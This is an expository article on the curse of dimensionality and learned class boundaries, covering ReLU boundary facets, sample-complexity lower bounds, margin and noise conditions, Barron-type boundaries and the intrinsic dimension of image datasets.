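# The curse of dimensionality and the resolution of learned class boundaries

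## What it means to resolve a class boundary

The curse of dimensionality is the tendency of many problems to grow exponentially harder as the number of variables rises. It is important in classification, the task of assigning each input to one of a few classes, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is called the input dimension. For the small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, d is 3,072.

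A classifier divides the input space into regions, and the surface between them is the class boundary. Training places this surface using a finite set of labelled examples. With two labels, positive and negative, the classifier usually computes a score f(x) for each input x and outputs "positive" when the score is above zero, so the boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. With more labels, each class has its own score, and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the points where their scores are equal.

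Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, a kind of neural network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A score built from such units can bend only where one of these results passes through zero, and it is linear everywhere else. The class boundary therefore consists of flat pieces, or facets, which are line segments when the input has two coordinates.

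A network with four hidden units can have a square class boundary. Two of the units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), add up to |x|, and the other two give |y|. The score √2 − |x| − |y| is positive inside a square standing on one corner, just large enough to hold a circle of radius 1, so the boundary has four facets. Training produces less regular boundaries. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows a network fitted to synthetic points in the plane, whose 20 hidden units cut the plotted area into 91 polygons. The boundary crosses some of these polygons, each in one straight segment, and the segments join end to end because the score is continuous.

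An, Bennamoun and Boussaid (2017), in *On the Compressive Power of Deep Rectifier Networks for High Resolution Representation*, called the number of facets in a boundary its resolution, by analogy with the resolution of a digital image. They argued that, for a fixed error, the number of facets needed to approximate a general smooth boundary grows exponentially with the input dimension d, which can be in the hundreds or thousands. Learning the facets one by one would then take exponentially many parameters and training examples. They concluded that high resolution requires a compressive representation, one with far fewer free parameters than the boundary has facets, and that deep networks can provide it. The argument moves from an exponential number of facets to exponential numbers of parameters and training examples, and each of these steps can fail separately.

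### Facets, parameters and examples

The phrase "the curse of dimensionality" comes from Richard Bellman, the mathematician who founded dynamic programming, a method for problems that involve a sequence of decisions. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces the phrase to the preface of a 1956 technical report. The curse follows from simple arithmetic. If we cut each axis of a space into 10 intervals, a square has 100 cells and a 20-dimensional cube has 10²⁰. A computer visiting a billion cells per second would need about 3,000 years to visit every cell in that cube.

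Bellman's own difficulty was storage. Tabulating a function of N variables at M values of each takes M^N places in memory. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, proposed using extra computing time in place of "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". They stored the coefficients of a polynomial instead of the table. With 100 values per axis, a function of five variables takes 10¹⁰ table entries, while a polynomial of degree 5 has 252 coefficients and one of degree 10 has 3,003. The polynomial is in effect a compressive representation, and it works only if the function is close to some polynomial of low degree. The paper's numerical test succeeded, but it had only one variable.

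A grid also shows why claims of "exponentially many" shift so easily from one quantity to another. Suppose a classifier stores a separate label for each of the 10²⁰ cells, and so has 10²⁰ parameters. If the label of one cell can't be used to predict the next, the classifier also needs an example from nearly every cell. A boundary that separates the floor of the cube from its ceiling must cross each of the 10¹⁹ columns of cells between them, so a version with one flat piece per column has at least 10¹⁹ facets. The numbers of parameters, examples and facets all grow exponentially with dimension, so it is easy to describe the problem without specifying which of them causes it.

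A sphere pulls them apart. In d dimensions, d + 1 numbers fix it: d for the centre c and one for the radius R. Yet no finite number of facets reproduces it exactly, since it is curved everywhere and a facet is flat. The number of examples behaves like the number of parameters. An input x lies inside the sphere when

‖x‖² − 2c·x + (‖c‖² − R²) ≤ 0,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The condition is linear in d + 1 unknowns, namely the entries of c and the single number ‖c‖² − R². Each labelled example therefore contributes one linear inequality, and a learner has only to find values that satisfy them all.

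Learning theory makes this precise through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of regions. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset, some region in the family contains that subset and none of the set's other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives balls in d dimensions as its first example, with a VC dimension of d + 1. In the plane, discs can shatter three points that do not lie on a line, but never four. By a standard theorem, the number of examples sufficient for a given error rate grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For a sphere, that number therefore grows about linearly with d, while the number of facets needed to approximate the sphere within a fixed volume error grows exponentially.

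The saving depends on knowing beforehand that the boundary is a sphere. An and colleagues remark that fitting separate linear units to a spherical boundary is more prone to overfitting than searching for the centre and radius directly. So their claim about training examples applies to a particular way of learning, and not to a learner with better prior knowledge.

A boundary can actually have more facets than its network has parameters. The square on its corner has a counterpart in each dimension d, with the score √d − |x₁| − … − |x_d|. The network needs 2d hidden units, and its boundary has 2^d facets, one for every pattern of signs among the coordinates. In 20 dimensions, that is 40 units and 1,048,576 facets. The facets cannot move independently, because changing the output weight of one hidden unit tilts half of them at once. In deeper networks, according to *The Geometric Structure of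 Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023), the number of pieces can similarly grow very fast with the number of layers, while most of the pieces remain highly dependent on one another.

A large number of facets also doesn't guarantee a close fit. The 20-dimensional shape just described encloses a ball of radius 1 and touches it at the middle of every facet, yet it has 171 times the ball's volume. The number of facets limits how closely a boundary of flat pieces can follow the true one, but it doesn't determine how closely a particular boundary does.

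*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) gives a formula with three adjustable real numbers that can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired, by storing unlimited information in their digits. Mao and Xu conclude that a bare parameter count is not a meaningful measure of efficiency, and they count bits instead. Unlike the sphere, this formula also shows that a problem can need few parameters but many examples. Thresholding the formula gives a classifier that can match any labelling of any finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite and no fixed number of examples is enough for every problem it can represent. A parameter count is meaningful only when each parameter has limited precision or the architecture restricts how those digits can be used.

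### Three measures of error

"For a fixed error" also has more than one meaning. An and colleagues use volume error, which is the volume on which the learned and true regions disagree, divided by the volume of the true region. If the true region is the unit disc and the learned region is the square around it, the volume error is (4 − π)/π, or about 27%. The same relative error in radius produces a larger volume error as the dimension grows. A radius 10% too large gives a volume error of 21% for a disc and 573% for a ball in 20 dimensions.

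Average error is the probability that a classifier mislabels an input drawn from the data distribution. Mistakes in regions where inputs never occur don't affect it. Some error may be unavoidable. If identical inputs are positive 70% of the time and negative 30%, even the best possible classifier mislabels 30% of them. Theorists therefore often study how much a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier.

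Robust error is the probability that some input within a fixed distance r of a randomly drawn input gets the wrong label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of "wrong label". The classifier's output at the moved input can count as wrong if it differs from the true label there, from the true label of the original input, or from the classifier's own output on the original input. The three definitions agree if no move of up to r changes the true class and the classifier labels the original input correctly.

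All these measures can disagree on a single example. Suppose the true positive region is a disc of radius 1. Half of the inputs are positive and spread evenly within 0.1 of its centre. The other half are negative and lie between 2 and 3 from the centre, so there is no data between 0.1 and 2. A classifier might learn any of three regions: the square around the disc, the disc with a hole of radius 0.1 at its centre, or the disc with parallel slits, 0.0001 wide and 0.01 apart, through that same central area.

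| Learned region | Volume error | Average error | Robust error at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square around the disc | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Disc with a central hole | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Disc with thin central slits | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50% |

The square is the worst of the three by volume but has no errors by the other two measures, because its corners extend only 1.41 from the centre, into the empty ring. The hole is small but contains every positive input. The slits remove almost no volume, but every positive input is either inside a slit or within reach of one.

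The square matters for the 2017 argument because the argument's facet count depends on volume error. An and colleagues say that resolution can be used to estimate a lower bound on classification errors, but misplaced volume causes errors only to the extent that inputs fall in it. If no inputs fall in the corners, a coarse boundary adds no errors on average.

A theorem by Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, explains the slit example. They compare the moved input's label with the original one, and measure how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible average error. They add two terms, the excess average error and the probability that a drawn input has a differently classified point within distance r, and show that the excess robust error lies between half this sum and the full sum. In the slit example the two terms are 0.5% and 50%,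 so nearly all the robust error comes from the nearness of the boundary rather than from ordinary mistakes. Paiton and colleagues found that real image classifiers also have boundaries close to natural images in many directions at once, which makes it easy to construct adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change the label.

### Dimension, smoothness and the need for data

Inputs rarely fill the space that contains them. Photographs of one cup on a turntable, under a lamp of adjustable brightness, may each have thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the angle and the brightness, describe every image. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe the data, so here k is 2 regardless of the number of pixels. The number of cells in a grid over the whole space grows exponentially with its dimension d, but the photographs would fall only in the cells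 along a thin, curved sheet.

A boundary can also be simple in that it does not wiggle much. Its smoothness, β, is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. At β = 1, a function can have corners, but its value can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. At β = 2, the same limit applies to its slope. Fractional values of β give intermediate degrees of smoothness. Smoothness can describe the boundary itself or, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the probability of a positive label as a function of the input. In both cases, examples in one place provide information about nearby points, which they could not do in the grid of unrelated cells.

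The sample complexity of a problem is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given error. Statisticians study how fast error can fall with more examples by fixing a class of problems, such as those with a certain smoothness and dimension, and judging each learning method by its largest error on any problem in the class. The minimax rate is the fastest decline in error with sample size that any method can guarantee across the class.

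A result on estimating a numerical function from noisy observations, a neighbouring task to classification, gives a sense of the numbers. For β no greater than 1, *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee a squared error at a given point that falls faster, up to a constant, than

n^(−2β/(2β + k)),

where n is the number of observations. It also gives a neural-network method that reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The exponent contains the intrinsic dimension and not the number of coordinates. With β = 1 and k = 2, the rate implies that a tenfold reduction in squared error takes about 100 times as many observations. With k = 20 it takes about 10¹¹ times as many. Both figures describe the hardest functions in the class, and a particular function with more structure than smoothness alone may need far fewer.

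## Why arbitrary boundaries need exponentially many examples and parameters, 1957–2018

The 2017 argument derived its exponential numbers of parameters and examples from facets. An older argument from statistics does not use facets, so it applies to every learning method and every way of storing a boundary. It starts from a boundary with many small features, each of which can take either of two forms, independently of the others.

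### One bump per cell

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and every label is correct. The class boundary is a nearly level surface halfway up the cube, with positive inputs below it and negative inputs above. The floor of the cube has d − 1 dimensions, so dividing it into cells of side h gives h^(−(d−1)) cells. Over each cell, the surface has a small smooth bump that goes either up or down.

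Smoothness limits the height of a bump. A bump of width h and height H has a curvature of about H/h². If β = 2, the curvature must stay bounded, so H can be at most about h². For general β, the limit is about h^β. A bump of the maximum height therefore has a volume of about h^(d−1) × h^β, or h^(β+d−1).

Only an example that falls inside a bump reveals which way it goes. Examples elsewhere would have the same label in either case, and the other bumps give no clue. With n examples, the average number per bump is n·h^(β+d−1). Choose h so that this average is 1. About 37% of the bumps then contain no example, and the learner can only guess them, getting half of them wrong. The bumps together fill a volume of about h^β, so the error is at least a constant times h^β. Substituting the chosen h gives

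error ≥ constant × n^(−β/(β+d−1)).

For β = 2 and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, h is 0.1 and the number of examples is 10^(d+1), which is 1,000 for d = 2 and 10²¹ for d = 20. The surface has 10 bumps for d = 2 and 10¹⁹ for d = 20. Extra smoothness can offset extra dimensions, because the exponent depends only on the ratio (d − 1)/β. With β = 19, a surface in 20 dimensions would need only about 10⁴ examples for the same error, again ignoring constants.

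Only about one example in a hundred falls in the thin layer that the bumps occupy, so the number of examples needed is the number of bumps divided by the error. A learner that could choose its own inputs and get their labels would place one input in each bump. It would need 10¹⁹ labels instead of 10²¹, but the number would still grow exponentially with d.

### Noise near the boundary

Real labels are often ambiguous near a boundary. In *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) work out how this affects the rate. They consider samples from two classes with probability densities f and g. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier chooses the first class wherever f ≥ g. They assume that the boundary of this region has smoothness β and that both densities are bounded, but not that the densities are smooth. They also assume a margin condition on the noise, which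 requires that for every small t, the volume where f and g differ by at most t is at most a constant times t^α.

The exponent α describes how sharply the classes separate. If f − g passes through zero at the boundary with a non-zero slope, α = 1. If the slope is also zero there but the curvature is not, α = 1/2. *Minimax fast rates for discriminant analysis with errors in variables* (2012) identifies α = ∞ as the most favourable case, where f − g jumps at the boundary, as it does for the noise-free cube.

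Mammen and Tsybakov's optimal rate for the excess average error is

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+α(d−1)/β)).

They prove it for β greater than d − 1. They also prove it for any smoothness when α = 1, provided that f − g changes at a bounded rate across the boundary. Their lower bound also uses bumps. As α grows, the exponent approaches β/(β+d−1), the exponent from the noise-free cube.

When α = 1, noise makes the labels inside a bump of height h^β nearly coin tosses, with a bias of only about h^β. Detecting a bias that small takes about h^(−2β) examples in the same bump, instead of one. But a boundary that misplaces a volume of h^β there adds only about h^(2β) to the average error, because even the best classifier is wrong almost half the time on those inputs.

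| Examples needed when β = 2, ignoring constants | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, volume error 0.01 | 10³ | 10²¹ |
| α = 1, volume error 0.01 | 10⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| α = 1, excess average error 0.01 | 3 × 10³ | 3 × 10¹² |

In 20 dimensions, a gradual change between the classes multiplies the number of examples needed to locate the boundary by 10,000, but it divides the number needed for near-optimal classification by several hundred million. All the figures for d = 20 are still far larger than those for d = 2.

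The saving in the last row depends on assuming that f − g has no jumps. The margin condition alone allows jumps, so the noise-free bumps remain possible for every α. When β is below d − 1, as it usually is in high dimensions, Mammen and Tsybakov show that choosing the β-smooth region with the fewest training errors gives an excess error of order n^(−β/(β+d−1)) for every α. Because of the bumps, no method can improve on this rate over the whole class.

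When β exceeds d − 1, the excess error falls faster than n^(−1/2), the usual rate for estimating a single number such as an average. For convex regions in the plane with α = 1, for example, it falls as n^(−4/7). In 20 dimensions, a rate faster than n^(−1/2) would require a boundary with more than 19 bounded derivatives.

### Counting the boundaries

The same bumps give a lower bound on the number of parameters. Each bump goes up or down, so N cells give 2^N possible boundaries. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(Wb) settings, and so can represent at most that many boundaries. To be able to represent all 2^N, it needs at least N/b parameters.

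A single stored boundary could serve for several patterns of bumps if they differ in only a few places, but this does not greatly reduce the size of the network needed. A standard result in coding theory guarantees a list of at least 2^(N/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least N/8 bumps. No single boundary can be close to two patterns on the list, so each needs its own setting of the network, and Wb must be at least N/8. For an error of ε, N is about ε^(−(d−1)/β). With β = 2, ε = 0.01 and d = 20, the network needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ 32-bit parameters. This bound depends on the limit on bits, so it does not apply to Mao and Xu's formula, which has three parameters of unlimited precision.

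This kind of count is called metric entropy, the logarithm of the smallest number of sets needed to come within ε of every set in a class. Dudley (1974), in *Metric Entropy of Some Classes of Sets with Differentiable Boundaries*, studied it for regions whose boundaries have bounded derivatives, using the volume of disagreement as one of two measures of distance. Mammen and Tsybakov cite that work for an upper bound on metric entropy proportional to ε^(−(d−1)/β), which has the same exponent as N. The bumps are therefore about as hard to store as any β-smooth boundary can be.

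Petersen and Voigtlaender showed in 2018 that deep ReLU networks match this bound on parameters. A network that can represent a boundary can't necessarily learn it from few examples, but there are matching results for learning too. *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (2022) studies deep networks under Mammen and Tsybakov's noise condition. It splits the excess error into one part from approximating the boundary and another from having a finite sample.

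Kim and Ohn (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Neural Boundary Detection from Unlabeled Noisy Images*, prove a similar result for finding an object in a noisy picture. Their network receives pixel positions and brightness values, but no labels showing which pixels belong to the object. Brightness has one distribution inside the object and another outside, so the change at the edge is abrupt. The misclassified area falls as n^(−β/(β+1)), up to logarithmic factors, which is the bump rate for d = 2. The outline may have corners, as long as the pieces between them are smooth.

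These results show that deep networks do as well as any method can over the whole class. This limit matters for An and colleagues' conclusion that high resolution requires a compressive representation. A representation with N/2 bits can describe at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N patterns exactly, a vanishing fraction. Compression therefore can't provide high resolution for arbitrary smooth boundaries. It can work only if the true boundary belongs to a much smaller family and the representation suits that family.

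### Learning from nearby examples

The bump argument gives the best rate that any method could achieve. Researchers also studied how particular methods behave, beginning with the simplest. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest example. With unlimited data, its error rate is at most twice that of the best possible classifier.

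In 1990, Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh, in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, calculated how quickly it approaches that limit. For smooth densities that stay above some positive minimum wherever inputs occur, they found

error with n examples ≈ limiting error + a/n^(2/d),

where a depends on how the classes overlap. The typical distance to the nearest of n examples shrinks only as n^(−1/d). In a 20-dimensional cube of side 1, even with a million examples, the nearest one is typically more than half a side away. The excess error is proportional to the square of this distance. With a = 1, bringing it down to 0.01 takes 100 examples for d = 2 and 10²⁰ for d = 20.

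Snapp and colleagues called their result an analytic validation of Bellman's curse. They also tested it on two overlapping bell-shaped classes in one to five dimensions, using up to 200 examples and at least 160,000 trials per estimate. These classes violate the assumption of a positive minimum density, but the errors still followed the predicted power law. The test was too small to show much about high dimensions. The constant a can also change with d, and it can be zero, for example when the two classes have identical distributions.

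Other methods share the slowness of nearest neighbours. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) proves that taking a vote among several neighbours matches the best known rates when the probability of a positive label varies smoothly and satisfies a margin condition. If no input has a label probability close to one half, the chance of disagreeing with the best classifier falls exponentially with n, with a bound of the form 2e^(−Cn).

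The constant C in this guarantee depends on the dimension, so the guarantee does not escape the curse. If inputs are evenly spread, and label probabilities change at a bounded rate and always differ from one half by at least 1/4, then with the paper's smoothness constant set to 1, C is about 2^(−67) in 20 dimensions. The guarantee becomes informative only at around 10²⁰ examples.

Many kernel methods also rely on nearby examples. Their score is a constant plus a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, each centred on a training example. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux argued in 2005–06 that such local methods also suffer from the curse of dimensionality. One example is parity, which labels each corner of a d-dimensional cube according to whether its coordinates, all 0 or 1, contain an odd number of ones. Neighbouring corners always have opposite labels, so predicting a corner's label from its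 neighbours gives the wrong answer. If the bell-shaped functions all have the same width and are centred on corners, at least 2^(d−1) of them, or 524,288 when d = 20, need non-zero weights to label every corner correctly.

A typical pattern of bumps has no short description, so it is hard for every method to learn. Parity, however, has a one-sentence rule and is hard to learn here only because the method treats closeness as evidence of a shared label. As with the sphere, the number of examples needed depends on the learner's assumptions.

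In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) divide a learner's error into bias, which comes from assuming the wrong form for the answer, and variance, which comes from depending too much on the particular training sample. A method that allows arbitrary boundaries has little bias, but it needs prohibitively large training sets to control its variance. A method that assumes, for example, a flat boundary needs far less data, but it will settle on the wrong answer if the boundary is curved. They concluded that a machine has almost no chance of mastering complex tasks unless its designers build suitable assumptions into it. They thought faster hardware would not help, because the limit is the number of examples.

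### Convex regions under Gaussian data

Convexity is one such assumption. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so its boundary can't have an arbitrary pattern of upward and downward bumps. In the best-studied case, inputs are drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve.

In *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area* (2008), Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio measured a region's complexity by its Gaussian surface area S, which is the probability that an input falls in a very thin layer around the boundary, divided by the layer's thickness. Their algorithm learns any region of surface area at most S to a fixed accuracy in time d^(O(S²)), where O(S²) means at most a constant times S². They also proved that every algorithm needs 2^(Ω(S²)) examples for this class, where Ω(S²)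 means at least a constant times S².

By a theorem of Keith Ball, the surface area of a convex region is at most of order d^(1/4), so S² is at most of order √d. *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes* (Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur, 2026) states that, as a result, exp(O(√d log d)) examples are enough to learn a convex region to a fixed accuracy. It also states that exp(Ω(√d)) examples are necessary at a sufficiently small fixed error, even if every label is correct.

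A bound exponential in √d grows much more slowly than one exponential in d, but it still grows quickly. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, 2^√d is about 5 × 10¹⁶, while 2^d is about 10⁹²⁵. The theorems leave constants in the exponent unspecified, so these figures only illustrate the difference in growth. The bounds hold the error fixed as the dimension grows, whereas the bump argument concerns how error falls as examples accumulate in a fixed dimension.

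Much as Bellman and Dreyfus replaced a table with a polynomial, the algorithm approximates the function that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside with a polynomial of degree about √d/ε², where ε is the squared error of the approximation. Such a polynomial has far too few coefficients to follow every detail of the boundary, but it is accurate enough on most Gaussian inputs.

If an arbitrary fraction of the labels may be wrong, the 2008 analysis requires a degree of order S²/ε⁴, where ε is now the allowed excess error. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) lowers this to about S²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At an excess error of 0.1, the degree falls by a factor of about 100. Because the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the degree, it falls by a much larger factor.

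The polynomial's positive region need not be convex, so De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2023) studied approximations that are always convex in *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces*. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat surface, and an intersection of halfspaces is a convex region with at most one facet per halfspace. They proved that (d/ε)^(O(d)) halfspaces can approximate any convex region to within a Gaussian error of ε. Gorodzha and colleagues used a more recent theorem by Nadimpalli to reduce this number to exp(O(d)) for fixed ε, and derived a bound on the number of examples from it.

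Their derivation closely follows the 2017 argument. First, some intersection of m = exp(O(d)) halfspaces comes within ε/2 of the true region. Second, the VC dimension of all intersections of m halfspaces is at most of order d·m·log m. Third, a number of examples roughly proportional to this VC dimension is enough for training error to estimate true error reliably. The learner then picks the intersection with the fewest training errors and succeeds with probability at least 2/3 from exp(O(d)) examples.

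Describing a region by its facets gives an exponent of d, while the polynomial needs an exponent of only about √d log d for the same regions, so learning them does not require the larger number of examples in the first bound. Even the number of facets may be higher than necessary, since the best lower bound for the worst convex region is exp(Ω(√d)) halfspaces. For a ball, this order is also enough under Gaussian error, but not under volume error. The constants in the 2026 bound make it useful for describing growth but not as a practical estimate, because the proof allows the exponent to increase as fast as ε^(−14) log(2/ε).

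The number of examples needed also depends on how they are drawn. *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009) studies a learner that receives only positive examples, drawn uniformly from inside an unknown convex region. According to Gorodzha and colleagues, learning the region to an error ε between 8/d and 1/8 takes exp(Ω(√(d/ε))) examples and queries, even if the learner can query whether points of its choice lie inside. They also report a later lower bound of exp(Ω(d)) for learning without such queries at a small fixed error.

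### The worst member of a large class

All these lower bounds concern the hardest members of a class, and a smaller class can be much easier to learn. *Learning Convex Concepts from Gaussian Distributions with PCA* points out that the lower bounds for convex sets do not apply to intersections of a polynomial number of halfspaces, such as a d-dimensional cube, which has only 2d facets. Similarly, if all the bumps on the surface went up, or if they alternated like the squares of a chessboard, a learner that knew the rule would need almost no examples. The counting argument proves that most patterns are irregular, but it doesn't show how often irregular patterns occur in practice.

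Geman and colleagues describe an industrial problem that needed far fewer examples than the worst case. Engineers at General Motors wanted to know which of 80 process variables made engine castings fail, and they had 470 examples. With d = 80, β = 2 and an error of 0.01, the bump formula gives a requirement of 10⁸¹ examples. A method that divides the input space into rectangular cells nevertheless found settings that cut the scrap rate by over 75%. The engineers needed only some good settings, not the whole boundary, and the statisticians adapted the method to conditions in the factory. Geman and colleagues considered such problems easy compared with those of perception.

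Snapp and colleagues had already noted that if a network's architecture suits the problem, a number of examples that typically grows only polynomially with dimension can be enough to find good weights. But in general one can't tell beforehand whether an architecture is suitable, so one has to search through possible architectures. They expected that search to require sample sizes similar to those of the nearest-neighbour classifier.

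## Simpler boundaries and low-dimensional data, from 1993

In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) identified a large class of functions that one simple network architecture can approximate at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Other researchers allowed more general boundaries and assumed instead that the data occupy only a small part of the input space.

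### Approximation by random units

Barron's condition uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Each wave varies in only one direction and has a frequency and an amplitude. Barron's constant is the sum, over all the waves, of frequency times amplitude:

C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω,

where the length of the vector ω is a wave's frequency and |f̂(ω)| is its amplitude. The slope of the function never exceeds C.

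Barron proved that, for any function with finite C on a ball of radius 1 and any distribution of inputs in that ball, some network with one hidden layer of m units approximates the function with a mean squared error of at most 4C²/m. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most 2C/√m. If C = 1, 400 units are enough for an error of 0.1, whether the input has two coordinates or 2,000.

The proof finds the network by random sampling. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a fine staircase of upward and downward steps can reproduce it. Barron showed that the whole function, apart from a constant, is an average of such steps, possibly infinitely many, with heights of at most 2C. Suppose m steps are drawn at random, with the probabilities they have in that average. At any input, the expected value of their mean equals the function's value, apart from the constant, and the variance is at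 most 4C²/m. The expected squared error over all inputs is therefore also at most 4C²/m, so at least one draw must have an error no larger than that. The number of dimensions does not enter this calculation, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and not on the size of the country.

The directions of the steps have to suit the function. If a designer fixes the units beforehand and training adjusts only their output weights, the squared error for the hardest functions in the class can't fall faster than m^(−2/d). In 20 dimensions, cutting that error tenfold then takes 10¹⁰ times as many units, instead of ten times as many.

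In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron also bounded the error of a network fitted to n examples. With a suitable number of units, the mean squared error is of order C√(d log n / n), so the dimension appears only as a factor of √d. The bound assumes that training finds good weights, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably does so in polynomial time.

C can also grow with the dimension d. For a single bell-shaped function, exp(−‖x‖²/2), C is at most √d, but for most other functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, it grows exponentially with d. A function with ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 continuous derivatives (1,538 for a CIFAR-10 image) has a finite C on any ball, but C may still be exponentially large, so smoothness is a poor guide to its size. Most of the irregular bump patterns must also have very large constants, because otherwise small networks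 could store them, which the counting argument rules out.

Parity shows how different this condition is from closeness. On the corners of the cube, parity is a single wave, and its constant is only πd. For 100 coordinates, Barron's theorem guarantees that some network of about 40 million units mislabels at most 1% of the corners. A local kernel method using bell-shaped functions of equal width would need at least 2⁹⁹ non-zero weights to label them all correctly. But a function with a large constant is not necessarily hard. A single unit can compute a majority vote among the coordinates, yet the constant calculated from the vote's waves on the corners grows faster than any polynomial in d.

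Changing the inputs can also shrink the constant. Barron suggested including the square of each coordinate as an extra input. A function of ‖x‖² then varies in only one direction of the enlarged space, and its constant no longer depends on d.

### Boundaries of Barron type

A class label jumps at the boundary, so it can't have a finite C. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers* (Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2020) applies the condition to the boundary instead. It assumes that on each part of the boundary, one coordinate is a function of the other d − 1 with a bounded C. For evenly spread inputs, a ReLU network with three hidden layers and about d + m units then achieves a volume error of order m^(−1/2), times a power of d. No network with suitably limited weights can achieve a rate faster than m^(−1/2 − 1/(d − 1)), so this rate is nearly the best possible in high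 dimensions.

With n examples, the error falls as n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of d. Reaching an error of 0.01 in 20 dimensions takes about 10⁸ examples, compared with 10²¹ for a general boundary with β = 2.

García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, added an assumption that few inputs lie near the boundary, with the fraction within distance t being at most a constant times t^γ. Mammen and Tsybakov's condition concerns noise in the labels instead of distance. Under the new assumption, the error falls as n^(−γ/(2+γ)), up to a logarithmic factor, and this rate approaches 1/n as γ grows.

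A margin also helps with ordinary smooth boundaries. García and Petersen quote an earlier bound by Kim, Ohn and Kim that changes the bump exponent to β/(β + (d − 1)/γ) when labels are noise-free. That removes the effect of dimension only if γ grows in proportion to d.

| Examples sufficient for error 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of d | d = 20 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary, β = 2, γ = 1 | 10²¹ | 10⁷⁸⁵ |
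| Smooth boundary, β = 2, γ = 5 | 6 × 10⁵ | 10¹⁵⁹ |
| Barron-type boundary, γ = 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Barron-type boundary, γ = 5 | 630 | 630 |

García and Petersen tested their rate on a spherical boundary in 3 and 50 dimensions and on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels each. They created margins by randomly discarding examples, especially those near the boundary. They couldn't measure distances to the boundary between the digits, so they used another network's confidence instead. With γ = 5, the loss on new examples fell about as fast as 1/n or slightly faster, and with small γ it fell more slowly. This supports the predicted effect of a margin, but it doesn't show that natural data have one, because García and Petersen imposed the margin themselves.

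### Data on a surface

The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, whose dimension k is much smaller than d. The photographs of a cup on a turntable are an example with k = 2. Without further limits, no finite data set could contradict the hypothesis, because a long and twisted enough curve can pass through any finite set of points. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes how Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan made it testable by considering only surfaces of a given dimension with a maximum volume and a minimum "reach". The minimum reach limits how sharply a surface can bend and how closely it can approach itself.

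On such a surface, k replaces d because only distances along the surface matter. Halving the spacing between examples takes about 2^k times as many of them, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) state in their derivation that the distance from a new input to the nearest of n examples shrinks as n^(−1/k). The class boundary has k − 1 dimensions where it crosses the surface, so the bump rate becomes n^(−β/(β+k−1)).

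### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Most estimates of k rely on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. On a k-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of points inside by about 2^k. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the maximum likelihood estimate from q neighbours is

k̂ = [ (1/(q − 1)) Σ log(T_q/T_j) ]^(−1),

with the sum running from j = 1 to q − 1. The estimate is large when all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance. Such differences become hard to measure as k grows. The median ratio between the distances to the second and first neighbours is 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 but only 1.02 for k = 30.

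*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to standard image collections, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. The estimated dimension ranged from 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although each ImageNet image had 150,528 values.

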